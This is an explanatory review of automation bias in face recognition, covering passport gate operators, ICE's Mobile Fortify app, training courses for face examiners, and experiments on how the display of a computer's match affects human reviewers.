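Frontex says an operator should watch a steady flow of travellers for no more than 30 minutes at a time, while Britain allows an hour. In *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, Neal (2024) reports that officers at Heathrow, Luton and Stansted routinely monitored the gates for more than an hour when inspectors visited in May 2023. Inspectors saw some officers do so for three times the recommended period. After an earlier inspection, the Home Office had accepted a recommendation to enforce the limit, reissued its instructions and marked the matter as closed. Its *Response to the re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2024) fully accepts five of the six new recommendations and partially accepts the other. Because officers were still exceeding the limit after the Home Office accepted the earlier recommendation, this is weak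 evidence that shifts have become shorter.

British gates send rejected travellers to a referrals officer, who is supposed to look for impostors. The officer can question the traveller and use a second face recognition camera at the desk. Official procedures say officers should "actively consider" using this camera, but Neal's inspectors didn't see anyone use it at any of the three airports.

Many of the travellers at the desks in Luton and Stansted had passed the face match. The gates had rejected them because Home Office records still showed old, unsuccessful applications to stay in Britain, even when a later one had succeeded. An officer who spends a shift clearing up database errors might start to treat every rejection as another false alarm, as baggage screeners did when most of their alarms were false. The inspectors didn't test for this or measure how many impostors got past the gates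 or the desks.

### How many impostors the gates may accept

Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control Systems* (2015) recommend that face recognition software at a gate accept no more than 0.1 percent of impostors and, at that setting, reject no more than 5 percent of rightful passport holders. They also recommend that an independent laboratory or official agency confirm both figures. The limits aren't binding on member states. The guidelines were still on Frontex's website in July 2026, which suggests that the agency has not replaced them.

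The EU has set separate limits for its Entry/Exit System, a database of travellers from outside the bloc. A search using both fingerprints and a face should miss no more than 1 percent of people on file and return a wrong person no more than 0.1 percent of the time, according to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for entry exit system*. Those limits are for one-to-many searches, so they don't apply when a gate compares a traveller with one passport.

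Laboratories usually measure false acceptances by pairing strangers more or less at random, but real impostors try to use the passport of someone who looks like them. Shamima Begum, a London schoolgirl, left Britain in 2015 on her older sister's passport. Software that meets a 0.1 percent limit on false acceptances when tested on random strangers may accept a much larger share of sisters.

Suppose a million people use the gates, 100 of them are impostors with well-chosen passports, and the software accepts 10 of those. It also rejects 5 percent of the honest travellers, the maximum rate Frontex recommends.

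| | Honest travellers | Impostors | Share who are impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected and sent to an officer | 49,995 | 90 | about 1 in 560 |
| Accepted by the gate | 949,905 | 10 | about 1 in 95,000 |

The officer at the desk rarely meets the people being looked for, but can look at each person and ask questions. The officer watching the gates would have to pick out ten people among 950,000 whom the software has already accepted. Missing one of them would be weak evidence of automation bias, because almost anybody would miss them.

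### When nearly every answer is "match"

In an earlier experiment, people missed about a quarter of mismatched face pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only 10 percent were. Melina Mueller and colleagues cite this result in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, and tested how a computer's answer affects people's decisions under the same conditions.

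Researchers showed Londoners 160 pairs of men's faces, 16 of which showed two different people. The mix of ethnicities followed London's census. The computer's answers came from a real face recognition system that had judged every pair correctly. Participants were told it had been right more than 99.9 percent of the time in earlier tests. They judged each pair alone and then again with the computer's answer. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 was a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

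Both kinds of answer made people better at telling the pairs apart, by about the same amount. Nobody scored 100 percent, although anyone could have by copying the computer's answers.

People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" required less likeness than the others before answering "same", so they were more likely to miss a mismatch. They did this even when judging a pair before seeing the computer's answer. Their cut-off was already low in the first 40 pairs and settled about halfway through the test. They seem to have learned to expect a match from a long run of "match" answers.

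The computer was never wrong, so it didn't mislead anyone about a particular pair. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the bare yes-or-no answers pushed people towards "match", but their follow-up makes this less certain. They gave the same pairs to 111 people who never heard about a computer, and those people leaned towards "match" about as much as the yes-or-no group. People may have leaned that way mostly because mismatches were rare. If so, the similarity scores reduced a bias that would have been there anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the 111 people rated every pair for likeness before judging it.

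The scores had a clearer effect on confidence. People who saw them changed their ratings less when a pair's score was close to the threshold, where a face recognition system is most likely to be wrong. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" changed their ratings as much on those pairs as on the easy ones.

Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the score. Under Frontex's technical guidelines, the operator's main screen need only show the overall result, with further details available on request. An operator who sees a row of green results can't tell which traveller barely passed. But showing scores could backfire if officers read a high score as a probability, and participants in this study had an explanation of the scale and a simple threshold of 0.5. The experiment also can't show how people treat a high score that is wrong.

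Impostors are much rarer at a real border than the one in ten used in the study, which should make the tendency to answer "match" worse. But border officers know the harm a missed impostor could do, which might make them more careful than the Londoners tested, who had no such reason to be. The researchers want a study of police and border staff.

### Two, five or ten seconds to look

Alysha Hua, Peter Hancock and Daniel Carragher tested how haste affects people's reliance on a computer's answers in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They had 129 Americans judge 78 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and then disappeared. Participants gave an answer, saw the computer's answer and then gave a final one without seeing the faces again. They knew that the computer was right 92.3 percent of the time.

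| Time to look | Correct before seeing the computer's answer | Correct afterwards | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The unaided figures follow from the averages that the researchers published.)

The computer helped most when people had the least time, narrowing the accuracy gap between the 2-second and 10-second conditions from 4.8 to 2.2 percentage points. People's mean accuracy was still well below the computer's own 92.3 percent at every time limit, so on average they relied on it too little, even at two seconds.

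Time pressure increased reliance, as the title claims, in the sense that people changed more answers. But they also made more initial mistakes, so they disagreed with the computer more often. At 2 seconds, people were wrong on 37.2 percent of pairs and changed 17.7 percent of their answers, a ratio of 48 percent. At 10 seconds, the ratio was 46 percent. Since the computer was nearly always right, people gave way in a little under half of their disagreements with it, however long they had looked. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that hurried people had more opportunities to switch. There is little sign here that haste made people more likely to defer when they disagreed.

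On the six pairs the computer got wrong, people abandoned a correct answer 18 percent of the time. The rate was 33 percent when their own answer had been a guess and 7 percent when they had felt sure. Accuracy on these pairs fell by 44 percent of its unaided level at 2 seconds, 45 percent at 5 seconds and 31 percent at 10 seconds. That looks like more over-reliance under pressure, but the difference between the conditions wasn't statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to settle the matter because each condition included only two of the computer's errors.

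Passport officers reportedly have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller, so the time limits are closer to the conditions of someone watching a bank of gates than of someone at a desk. An officer at a desk can also look again when the computer's result differs from their own, which might correct some of the officer's mistakes or reveal some of the computer's.

### A face search on a phone

US immigration officers also use face recognition away from the border. The smartphone app Mobile Fortify scans a person's face and searches for it in several government databases, according to *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026). Officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection used the app during a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to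 4,000 arrests, but that figure doesn't show how many began with a scan.

The technology came from border control (Techdirt, *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters*, 2025). Border software can usually compare a traveller with one passport, but an officer on the street may have only a face to start with, so the app has to run a one-to-many search to find a name.

Local police are getting the technology too. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app for checking immigration status. Raw Story (2026), in *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition*, puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states and calls the app the ICE Task Force Module. Anderson (2026) reports in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial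 recognition app* that some departments can already use it.

Raw Story also reports that the app searches a database of 250 million. If those were 250 million different people, software that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in every million would return an average of 250 false candidates per search. An average of one would require a false match rate of one in 250 million, which is far stricter than any setting Edakoth and colleagues tested. At their strictest settings, reviewers accepted a fifth of the false matches. An officer using the app in the street would judge even closer lookalikes, on a small screen and with the person standing there.

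In January 2026, 404 Media reported on a federal case in Oregon in which officers had scanned a detained woman twice with Mobile Fortify and the app had returned two different names, at least one of them wrong. According to Wired's account of testimony in the case, the agent was unsure about both results. Doubting the app in this way is the opposite of the usual automation bias. One case can't show how often the app makes such mistakes.

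The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, has defended the app as lawful and said it uses a deliberately high match threshold. That description omits the false match rate and the size of the database, which are both needed to judge whether the threshold prevents enough false matches.

### When the agency tells officers to believe the match

In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials had described an apparent match in the Mobile Fortify app as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. He said an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen. This is a politician's account of what officials told Congress, and any written instruction could be narrower.

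If Thompson's account is right, the problem differs from the one in the experiments. Hua's participants deferred to the computer without being told to. An ICE officer who disregards a birth certificate because the agency treats the match as definitive may have no automation bias. The officer may have compared the faces carefully, noticed that they look different and still followed the agency's position.

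Training people to recognise automation bias can help only officers who defer to the system out of habit. It might prompt them to look at the photograph again or ask for another document. It can't help much if the agency has decided that the other document doesn't count. A well-trained officer would then have to choose between the training and the agency's rule, and would probably get into more trouble for ignoring the rule.

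Thompson described officers as allowed, but not ordered, to ignore the certificate, so a careful officer could still check it. But this permission removes one of the main reasons to check, which is that the officer might be held responsible for not checking. It also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether an officer acted out of habit or followed policy. If an officer detains a citizen, the agency can say that the officer used discretion, and the officer can say that the agency called the match definitive.

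There is a reasonable case for telling officers to defer to the software to some extent. In many experiments, people have made decisions less accurate by overruling good software. Hua's participants would have scored 92 percent instead of about 79 if they had followed the computer every time. An agency that had read only this research might sensibly tell officers to stop second-guessing the software about whether two faces match.

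That argument doesn't extend to birth certificates. The participants in those studies had only the faces to compare, and the software was better at comparing them. A birth certificate is a different kind of evidence, which the software hasn't used. Suppose the app matches 1,000 people to the records of non-citizens. It is right about 950 of them, and the other 50 are citizens. If 30 of the citizens can produce a birth certificate, and 19 of the non-citizens (2 percent) produce a forged or borrowed one, an officer will see 49 certificates. The match is wrong in 30 of those 49 cases (61 percent), even though 95 percent of all the app's matches are right.

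A birth certificate has no photograph and is easy to borrow, so an agency has good reason to verify it, for example by asking questions or contacting the office that issued it. But even if 10 percent of the non-citizens could produce a false one, the match would still be wrong in about a quarter of the cases where someone showed a certificate (30 out of 125), so an officer could not reasonably ignore the certificate.

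European rules give passports more protection. Under an EU regulation quoted in Frontex's guidelines, a failed biometric match "in itself shall not affect the validity of the passport" for crossing an external border. When a gate rejects a traveller's face, the operator decides what to do next, and some systems let the operator admit the traveller anyway.

CASRA advises requiring airport screeners to send every flagged bag for a second search. Under this rule, screeners must obey the alarm, but a colleague then finds out whether it was right. An immigration agency could write a similar rule for its phone app, requiring officers to follow up every match and to check any evidence of citizenship before detaining someone.

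## Training and selecting people to compare faces

Detroit agreed to train its detectives after police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, and British police leaders pointed to their training when the bias in their software became public. Such training might teach people to compare faces better, to notice when the computer is wrong, or to follow the rules on what they may do after a match. An officer who knows that a match isn't grounds for arrest may still be unable to tell two similar men apart, and a skilled examiner may still defer to the computer when its result differs from their own judgment.

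Researchers know most about the skill of comparing faces, which they usually test without showing anyone a computer's answer.

### Passport officers after years in the job

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney passport office during normal working hours. The officers had an average of more than eight years in the job. Nearly all had taken a short course that taught them to break a face into parts and compare each one.

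In one test, students handed numbered cards to 30 officers at their desks. The officer typed the number into a laptop, which for ten seconds displayed a photograph of either that student or another who looked similar. The students didn't know which was shown, so they couldn't give the answer away by looking nervous. The officers rejected 6 percent of the genuine photographs and accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent ones.

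Checking real passports is harder than this test. The test's genuine photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each impostor's picture from a group of 17 students of the same sex. Someone travelling on a borrowed passport can look for a much closer lookalike.

Thirty officers also took the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs of photographs. They averaged 79.2 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the general public, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third test, officers took much longer than students to judge pairs of photographs, but did better only at matching a new photograph to the same person's official ID. Length of service didn't predict accuracy in any of the three tests. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* similarly found that officers who checked candidate lists every day did no better than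 students.

White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. They may not know that the task is hard, since everyone recognises friends and relatives easily.

The little feedback officers get may also mislead them. Suppose an officer with the error rates from the desk test sees 10,000 applicants, 25 of whom are impostors. The officer would wrongly reject about 600 honest people, many of whom would protest or produce other documents, and accept three or four impostors, who would say nothing. Nearly all the mistakes the officer heard about would come from being too strict, which might teach the officer to accept weaker likenesses. Airports avoid this problem by showing baggage screeners fictional threats, which reveal misses.

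### Courses that trainees liked

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses from a private biometrics company and government agencies in four countries. All taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Fewer than half mentioned that comparing strangers' faces is difficult, and only two gave any error rates.

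The researchers then tested four of the courses. People judged face pairs before and after their course, as did control groups who took unrelated or ineffective training.

| Course | People trained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | No gain on any of three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 staff at an Australian government agency | No gain on any of three tests |
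| Three days in person | 32 police officers and civilian staff in the UK | Small gain on clear photographs, none on pairs typical of police casework |

The result for the half-day course is the strongest evidence against such training, because the trainees compared faces as part of their jobs and there were enough of them to detect a useful gain. About half had taken such training before, but the first-time trainees didn't improve either.

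After the three-day course, trainees judged 93 percent of the Glasgow pairs correctly. Those photographs are clear and were taken on the same day. Trainees scored 72 percent when comparing a mugshot with a poorer image, such as a still from a security camera, and students without useful training scored 71 percent. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor images may not contain the fine detail that the course teaches people to compare.

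Even the gain on clear photographs is somewhat uncertain, because each version of the Glasgow test had only 17 or 18 pairs. One lucky answer could raise a person's score by nearly six percentage points.

Trainees can't be relied on to notice that a course has failed to make them more accurate. After the half-day course, 93 percent believed they had improved, as did 31 percent of the control group, who had studied conflict resolution. This false confidence could do harm, because many organisations treat attendance as proof of competence. A detective who hears that a "trained" reviewer confirmed a match may see less need to check an alibi.

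Forensic examiners outperform the public at comparing faces, and *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* describes research attributing their advantage to rigorous training and experience as well as innate ability. Their training includes long mentoring by senior colleagues, who can tell them when they are wrong. But agencies may also hire people who are already good at the task, or such people may seek out the job. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow recruits from their first day. Without such a study, examiners' performance doesn't justify giving everyone else a half-day course.

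### Looking at ears and moles

One short course did work. Its designers based their approach on a 1987 study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Researchers in that study interviewed an expert with 50 years' experience, learned which tiny feature to look at, and taught it to novices in a minute. The novices became as accurate as professionals.

Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, looked for the equivalent in faces. In earlier work, examiners had rated how similar two faces were on each of eleven features. Their ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as scars, moles and freckles, best predicted whether the faces belonged to the same person. Novices paid more attention to the eyes and the shape of the face.

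The researchers divided 60 students into three groups. One group spent about six minutes learning to compare ears and facial marks, another learned to compare mouths and face shapes, and the third studied conflict resolution. Each student judged 84 difficult pairs before the lesson and 84 after it.

The study measures accuracy as the chance that a student would rate a same-person pair as more alike than a different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The group that learned about ears and marks improved by 6 percent, from 0.83 to 0.88. The mouth group went from 0.82 to 0.83 and the conflict-resolution group, which served as the control, went from 0.87 to 0.85. Both of these changes could be due to chance. The control group's higher starting score complicates the comparison, but the result held when the researchers allowed for starting scores. Weak performers seemed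 to benefit most.

A second experiment, reported in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* (Carragher, Towler and colleagues, 2022), supported the finding. Forty-six people took the same lesson online, typically in under two minutes. It improved their matching of masked faces, in which the ears and upper face remain visible, by about 5 percent compared with a control group.

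This lesson could be especially useful to someone who checks a computer's matches, because it teaches people to look at marks that the software typically ignores. But neither experiment showed people a computer's answer.

It is also unclear how many false matches the lesson would prevent. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* describes an experiment in which rating features one by one helped people with same-person pairs but not with different-person pairs. Training with that effect would help police find more culprits but wouldn't better protect innocent people. The accuracy score in the ear-and-mole study combines both kinds of pair, so the 6 percent gain doesn't show whether the lesson reduced false matches. And the benefit was largest when the features were clearly visible, which they often aren't in stills from shop cameras.

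According to UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021), several Australian and international organisations were looking to adopt the lesson. It is short enough to try, provided the organisation tests its staff afterwards rather than relying on their feedback.

### Professionals who gave way to a wrong answer

Being better at comparing faces might also help people reject a computer's wrong answers. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) compared 28 professionals with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces. After giving an answer, they saw a label reading "same" or "different", rated how much they trusted it from 0 to 100, and answered again. They knew that the labels came from an AI system of unknown reliability. Half the labels were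 wrong.

| | Final answer correct, right label | Final answer correct, wrong label | Trust in right labels | Trust in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95% | 72% | 55 | 35 |
| Novices | 88% | 68% | 72 | 52 |

Wrong labels hurt both groups' performance. The professionals had a clear advantage when the label was right, but their smaller advantage when it was wrong could be due to chance.

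Their d′, the measure of how well people tell faces apart, was 2.93 with correct labels and 1.21 with wrong ones. The lower score probably reflects how Ng grouped the answers rather than people seeing the faces less clearly. A wrong label makes people reject some true matches and accept some false ones. Both errors lower d′ when a researcher analyses all the wrongly labelled pairs together, even if people see the faces as clearly as before.

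If the labels changed only how much likeness people demanded, their underlying sensitivity D and the gap g between their criteria after "different" and after "same" follow from two equations:

d′ with right labels = D + g

d′ with wrong labels = D − g

D is 2.07 and g is 0.86 for the professionals. The novices' d′ was 2.23 with right labels and 0.99 with wrong ones, which gives a D of 1.61 and a g of 0.62. On this reading, the professionals saw the differences between faces better but moved their cut-off at least as far as the novices did. The samples are too small to show that they moved it further, although wrong labels also had a larger effect on the professionals in Ng's own statistical model.

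The professionals said they trusted the labels less, but this seems to have protected them very little. They wrongly changed their answers on 14.8 percent of same-person pairs and 8.8 percent of different-person pairs, compared with 15.5 and 9.4 percent for novices. The trust ratings may not be a good measure of scepticism, because people gave them after judging the faces themselves. A low rating may only mean that the label disagreed with their own answer.

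Seventeen of the professionals were forensic examiners and only two described themselves as police investigators, so they were not typical police reviewers. They may also have been used to better software and given the labels the weight that a good system would deserve. Being good at comparing faces did not make them immune to automation bias. The experiment compared existing groups and trained nobody, so it can't show whether a course on automation bias would have helped.

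### Do warnings about errors work?

The simplest training against automation bias is a one-sentence warning on the screen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments, none of which involved faces. Participants pretended to be doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by deciding which of two colours was more common in pictures of cells.

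An AI system labelled 60 samples and always got the same kind wrong, a 60/40 mix of the two colours. These made up ten of the 60. Participants then judged 25 more samples without it. The table shows how often they made mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI misjudged. (The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.)

| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
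|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning that AI can be wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: the same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: the same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20 percent of recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who read no figure, though the difference was reliable only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Their error rate did not differ reliably from that of people who read that 80 percent were right. The paper recommends stressing errors over accuracy, which is harmless advice but goes beyond this result.

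The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made no reliable difference while the AI was on, and people who read it made eight times as many errors as people who had no AI. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24 percent with the warning and 32 percent without it, so the warning probably helps modestly.

The paper also concludes from the third experiment that warnings stop people from copying the AI's mistakes after they stop using it. At that stage, people who had been warned no longer differed reliably from people who had never used the AI, while unwarned people still did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ reliably from each other, so the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

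A warning would probably help less with faces. Anyone who looked carefully at the cells could see that the AI was wrong; without the AI, the error rate was 4 percent. When two strangers look similar, a warned reviewer may not know which matches to suspect and might overrule correct answers. In Barragan and colleagues' experiment with masked faces, telling volunteers how often the algorithm was right did not make them more accurate.

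In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied people choosing job applicants with an AI system's help. Those told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to choose better applicants, although this is only a correlation. Making pilots accountable was just as ineffective in the 1990s, so reminding officers that the decision is theirs seems a poor substitute for telling them how the software fails.

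None of these experiments trained officers to resist automation bias and then tested them on wrong face matches. The passport and police staff who took the professional courses were not shown a computer's answers, Ng's professionals received no training, and Vicente and Matute's participants were members of the public looking at coloured cells. A direct test would assign officers to a course at random and then mix false matches from real software into their work. It would need to count the true matches they rejected as well as the false ones they accepted, since a course that made everyone say "different" would otherwise look like a success. Testing them again months later would show whether the effect lasted. The best training is probably practice with the software's mistakes, since practice with a failing aid improved people's checking in the Berlin control-room experiments.

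### Hiring people who are already good at it

The Sydney officers worked in the same office and most had taken the same course, yet some got every pair right in a test while others scored below 70 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent. White and colleagues therefore propose choosing staff by ability. People's scores stay fairly stable when they repeat the same test, so a high score is not just luck.

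A good score on one test is a weaker guide to performance on another, however. Among 28 officers who took both, the correlation between the Glasgow score and success at spotting impostors at the desk was 0.43. Suppose an agency hires the top quarter of applicants on the Glasgow test. If scores follow a bell curve, these people average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on that test. At the desk, they would be expected to average only

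1.27 × 0.43 ≈ 0.55

standard deviations above the mean. That would put a typical recruit ahead of about 71 percent of unselected staff at spotting impostors. This is a worthwhile gain for a short test, but with so few officers the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The Glasgow score did not predict who would wrongly reject genuine photographs, probably because almost everyone did well on those.

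*Face matching and metacognition* cites evidence that super-recognisers, people with extraordinary natural ability to recognise faces, match faces more accurately and more confidently than average. Their confidence could be useful when a computer is wrong, because people in the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues rarely gave up a correct answer when they felt sure of it. But Ng left super-recognisers out of the comparison of professionals and novices, so that study can't show whether they would keep a correct answer when the computer disagreed.

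Agencies also need to test how well people match faces. White and colleagues note that remembering faces only weakly predicts skill at matching them, so an officer known for spotting wanted people in a crowd may be only average at comparing two photographs of strangers. Even highly skilled people are less accurate when the image is poor. Carragher and colleagues cite research in which super-recognisers were better than other people at matching masked faces, but masks reduced their accuracy by as much as everyone else's.

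When selecting reviewers who will work with software, agencies might also consider applicants' attitudes to computers. In the earlier experiment, in which 160 Americans used a computer that was right 95 percent of the time, most people did worse than the computer. But 37 people matched its score and another 37 beat it, including 15 who got all 40 pairs right by rejecting both of the computer's mistakes and accepting its other 38 answers.

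The 74 people who matched or beat the computer had averaged 86 percent when working alone, compared with 79 percent for the rest. People who trusted automation more also tended to score higher with its help. These results suggest recruiting people who are skilled and willing to use the software. But the computer made only two mistakes for people to catch. Someone who never overruled a correct answer and had an even chance of spotting each mistake would get a perfect score one time in four, so some of the 15 may have been lucky.

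Selecting people for their trust in computers would also be risky. On pairs of faces that the computer got wrong, people who trusted it and people who didn't were both about 78 percent accurate when they couldn't see its answers. When they could, accuracy was 53 percent among those who trusted it and 67 percent among those who didn't. An agency that mainly wants to avoid false arrests should therefore select people for their skill at comparing faces, not their trust in the software.

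### What agencies and guidelines require

A 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that many agencies didn't require users of face recognition to train in it and that few users had done so, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*.

Studies of professional courses suggest that an untrained user may compare faces about as well as someone fresh from a half-day course. But untrained users may not know what a match allows them to do, as inspectors found was true of some British investigators. A short course can teach this, and a supervisor can check whether people have learned it by asking a few questions. To find out whether they then follow the rules, the supervisor has to read their case files.

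The main professional guidelines come from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, whose members include the FBI, London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian Passport Office. According to Towler and colleagues, its training guidelines recommend covering the principles of comparison, automated face recognition systems, images and how people process them, knowledge of the face, and legal issues. Training based on this list could cover comparison skill, the software's weaknesses and the rules. The group also advises examiners to describe and compare features across the whole face, so a reviewer who has learned to check ears and moles should give them priority but still compare the other features.

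Agencies decide how far to follow these recommendations. The guidelines cite no research showing that the recommended training works, and the short courses that failed to improve anyone's accuracy met the guidelines. To find out whether its reviewers can compare faces, an agency has to test them, which can be quick. The Sydney passport officers saw all 40 pairs of the Glasgow test in four minutes.

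## Hiding or delaying the computer's answer

Howard and colleagues found that a label beside two faces changes how similar the faces must look before people call them a match. If seeing the computer's answer causes that shift, reviewers who judge the faces before seeing the answer should avoid it. But this protects only their first judgement. They may change their minds once they see the answer, and the final decision is usually the one that lets a traveller through or gives a detective a name.

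### Changing what the screen shows

A simpler approach leaves the answer on the screen and changes the information around it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. People judged pairs of men's faces with help from FaceNet, a freely available face recognition network that was right on about 93 percent of the pairs. The mistakes were the network's own, whereas in most earlier experiments the researchers had made them up.

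In the first experiment, 94 people judged 192 pairs. They judged a quarter of the pairs without help and the rest with help from a system whose accuracy was given as 95 percent, 70 percent or unknown, although the same network supplied every answer. The help reliably improved their performance when the accuracy was given as 95 percent or unknown, and the gain at 70 percent narrowly missed statistical significance. Performance did not differ reliably among the three conditions with help, so stating the accuracy brought no clear benefit.

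In the second experiment, 50, 10 or 5 percent of the pairs showed two different people. The 78 participants were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare, but their overall accuracy did not change reliably. This was a weak test because each condition used different faces and the 5 percent condition had only two mismatches.

In the third, 75 people saw a similarity score beside the computer's answer for half of 160 pairs. The score made them more confident in their decisions and raised their accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, but it helped only when the computer was right. When the computer was wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with the score, though the difference could be due to chance.

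Participants were about 19 percentage points less accurate when the network was wrong than when it was right in the first experiment, and 29 points less accurate in the third. Kokje and colleagues call this substantial over-reliance, but part of the gap probably arose because the network may fail on pairs that people also find hard. Eleven of its 14 mistakes were on Arab faces, which may have been harder for the participants, nearly all of whom were white. Measuring how much of the gap the network's answers caused requires knowing how people judged the same pairs before seeing those answers.

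### Judging first, then seeing the answer

*The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure* (Hua, 2023), an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, compared two procedures. In one, 74 people judged each pair of faces, saw the computer's answer and then gave a final decision. In the other, 74 people saw the answer together with the faces. The computer was right 95 percent of the time.

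Final accuracy was similar in the two groups. Hua had expected people who judged first to overrule more of the computer's mistakes, but they were right on 64.5 percent of the pairs the computer got wrong, compared with 68.2 percent for people who saw its answer at once. That gap could easily be chance, but the result gives no evidence that judging first helped. The people who saw the answer at once also came from an earlier study, so other differences between the groups might have affected the gap.

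On the pairs the computer got wrong, about 78 percent of first judgements in the thesis were correct. People gave up roughly 18 percent of those correct answers after seeing the computer's, so committing to an answer evidently doesn't ensure that people stick to it.

### Asking for the answer

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two other arrangements, showing people the computer's answer only on request or only when it contradicted their own. The experiments again used FaceNet, and this time 92.5 percent of its answers were correct. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often, and the best-performing tenth earned a bonus.

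In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. For half of the pairs, the computer's answer appeared with the faces. For the other half, people had to press a key to see it, which they did 27 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two halves. People did slightly better seeing the answer at once when the computer was right, and slightly better when they had to press a key if it was wrong, but the second difference was not reliable.

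People agreed with the computer more often when they had asked for its answer than when the answer appeared automatically. They agreed with it less often on the pairs where they hadn't asked. They presumably asked about the pairs they couldn't decide, where they had little reason to reject an answer, so the higher agreement doesn't show that asking makes people more trusting. Having to ask for the answer didn't change how often people were right.

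Another 77 people always saw "match" or "mismatch" but, for half of the pairs, had to ask for the similarity score. They asked 13 percent of the time. After asking, they agreed with the computer less often than people who saw the score automatically, probably because they asked when they already doubted its answer. Overall accuracy again did not change. According to the paper's abstract, this arrangement reduced over-reliance, but the improvement when the computer was wrong was not statistically reliable, and people who had asked for a score also rejected more of the computer's right answers.

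Their doubts were somewhat informative. They asked for the score on 20 percent of the pairs the computer got wrong and 12 percent of those it got right. The computer was therefore wrong on about 12 percent of the pairs where they asked for the score, compared with 7.5 percent of all pairs. An agency could log such requests and give those cases a second look, though the computer would still be right in most of them.

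### Seeing the answer only after a disagreement

In the last experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without help and 40 with the computer's answer beside the faces. For another 40 pairs, they answered first, saw the computer's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their decision. They were more accurate with either kind of help than without it. The table gives the results per 1,000 decisions, calculated from the paper's percentages.

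| Final decision | Answer shown at once | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 923 | 932 |
| Wrong: rejected the computer's right answer | 56 | 40 |
| Wrong: accepted the computer's wrong answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong: had already made the computer's mistake, so never saw its answer | – | 19 |

The difference in overall accuracy, 92.3 against 93.2 percent, was not statistically reliable. In all, people shared more of the computer's mistakes with the disagreement-only design (28 per 1,000 decisions) than when they saw the answer at once (21), and this difference was reliable. The last row shows this result, although the design looks better on both kinds of error in the second and third rows.

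Kokje and colleagues also report a comparison without the last row, and there the disagreement-only design does better on wrong answers. This comparison is unfair because people who saw the answer at once presumably made many of the same mistakes on their own, but theirs still count as over-reliance.

The first judgements show how much of the over-reliance was real. Before seeing any answer, people were wrong on 26 percent of the pairs that the computer misjudged. People who saw its wrong answer at once were wrong on 28 percent. Most of the errors that looked like deference would therefore have happened without a computer. (Each figure rests on only 258 decisions, so the true effect of the wrong answers could be several points larger.)

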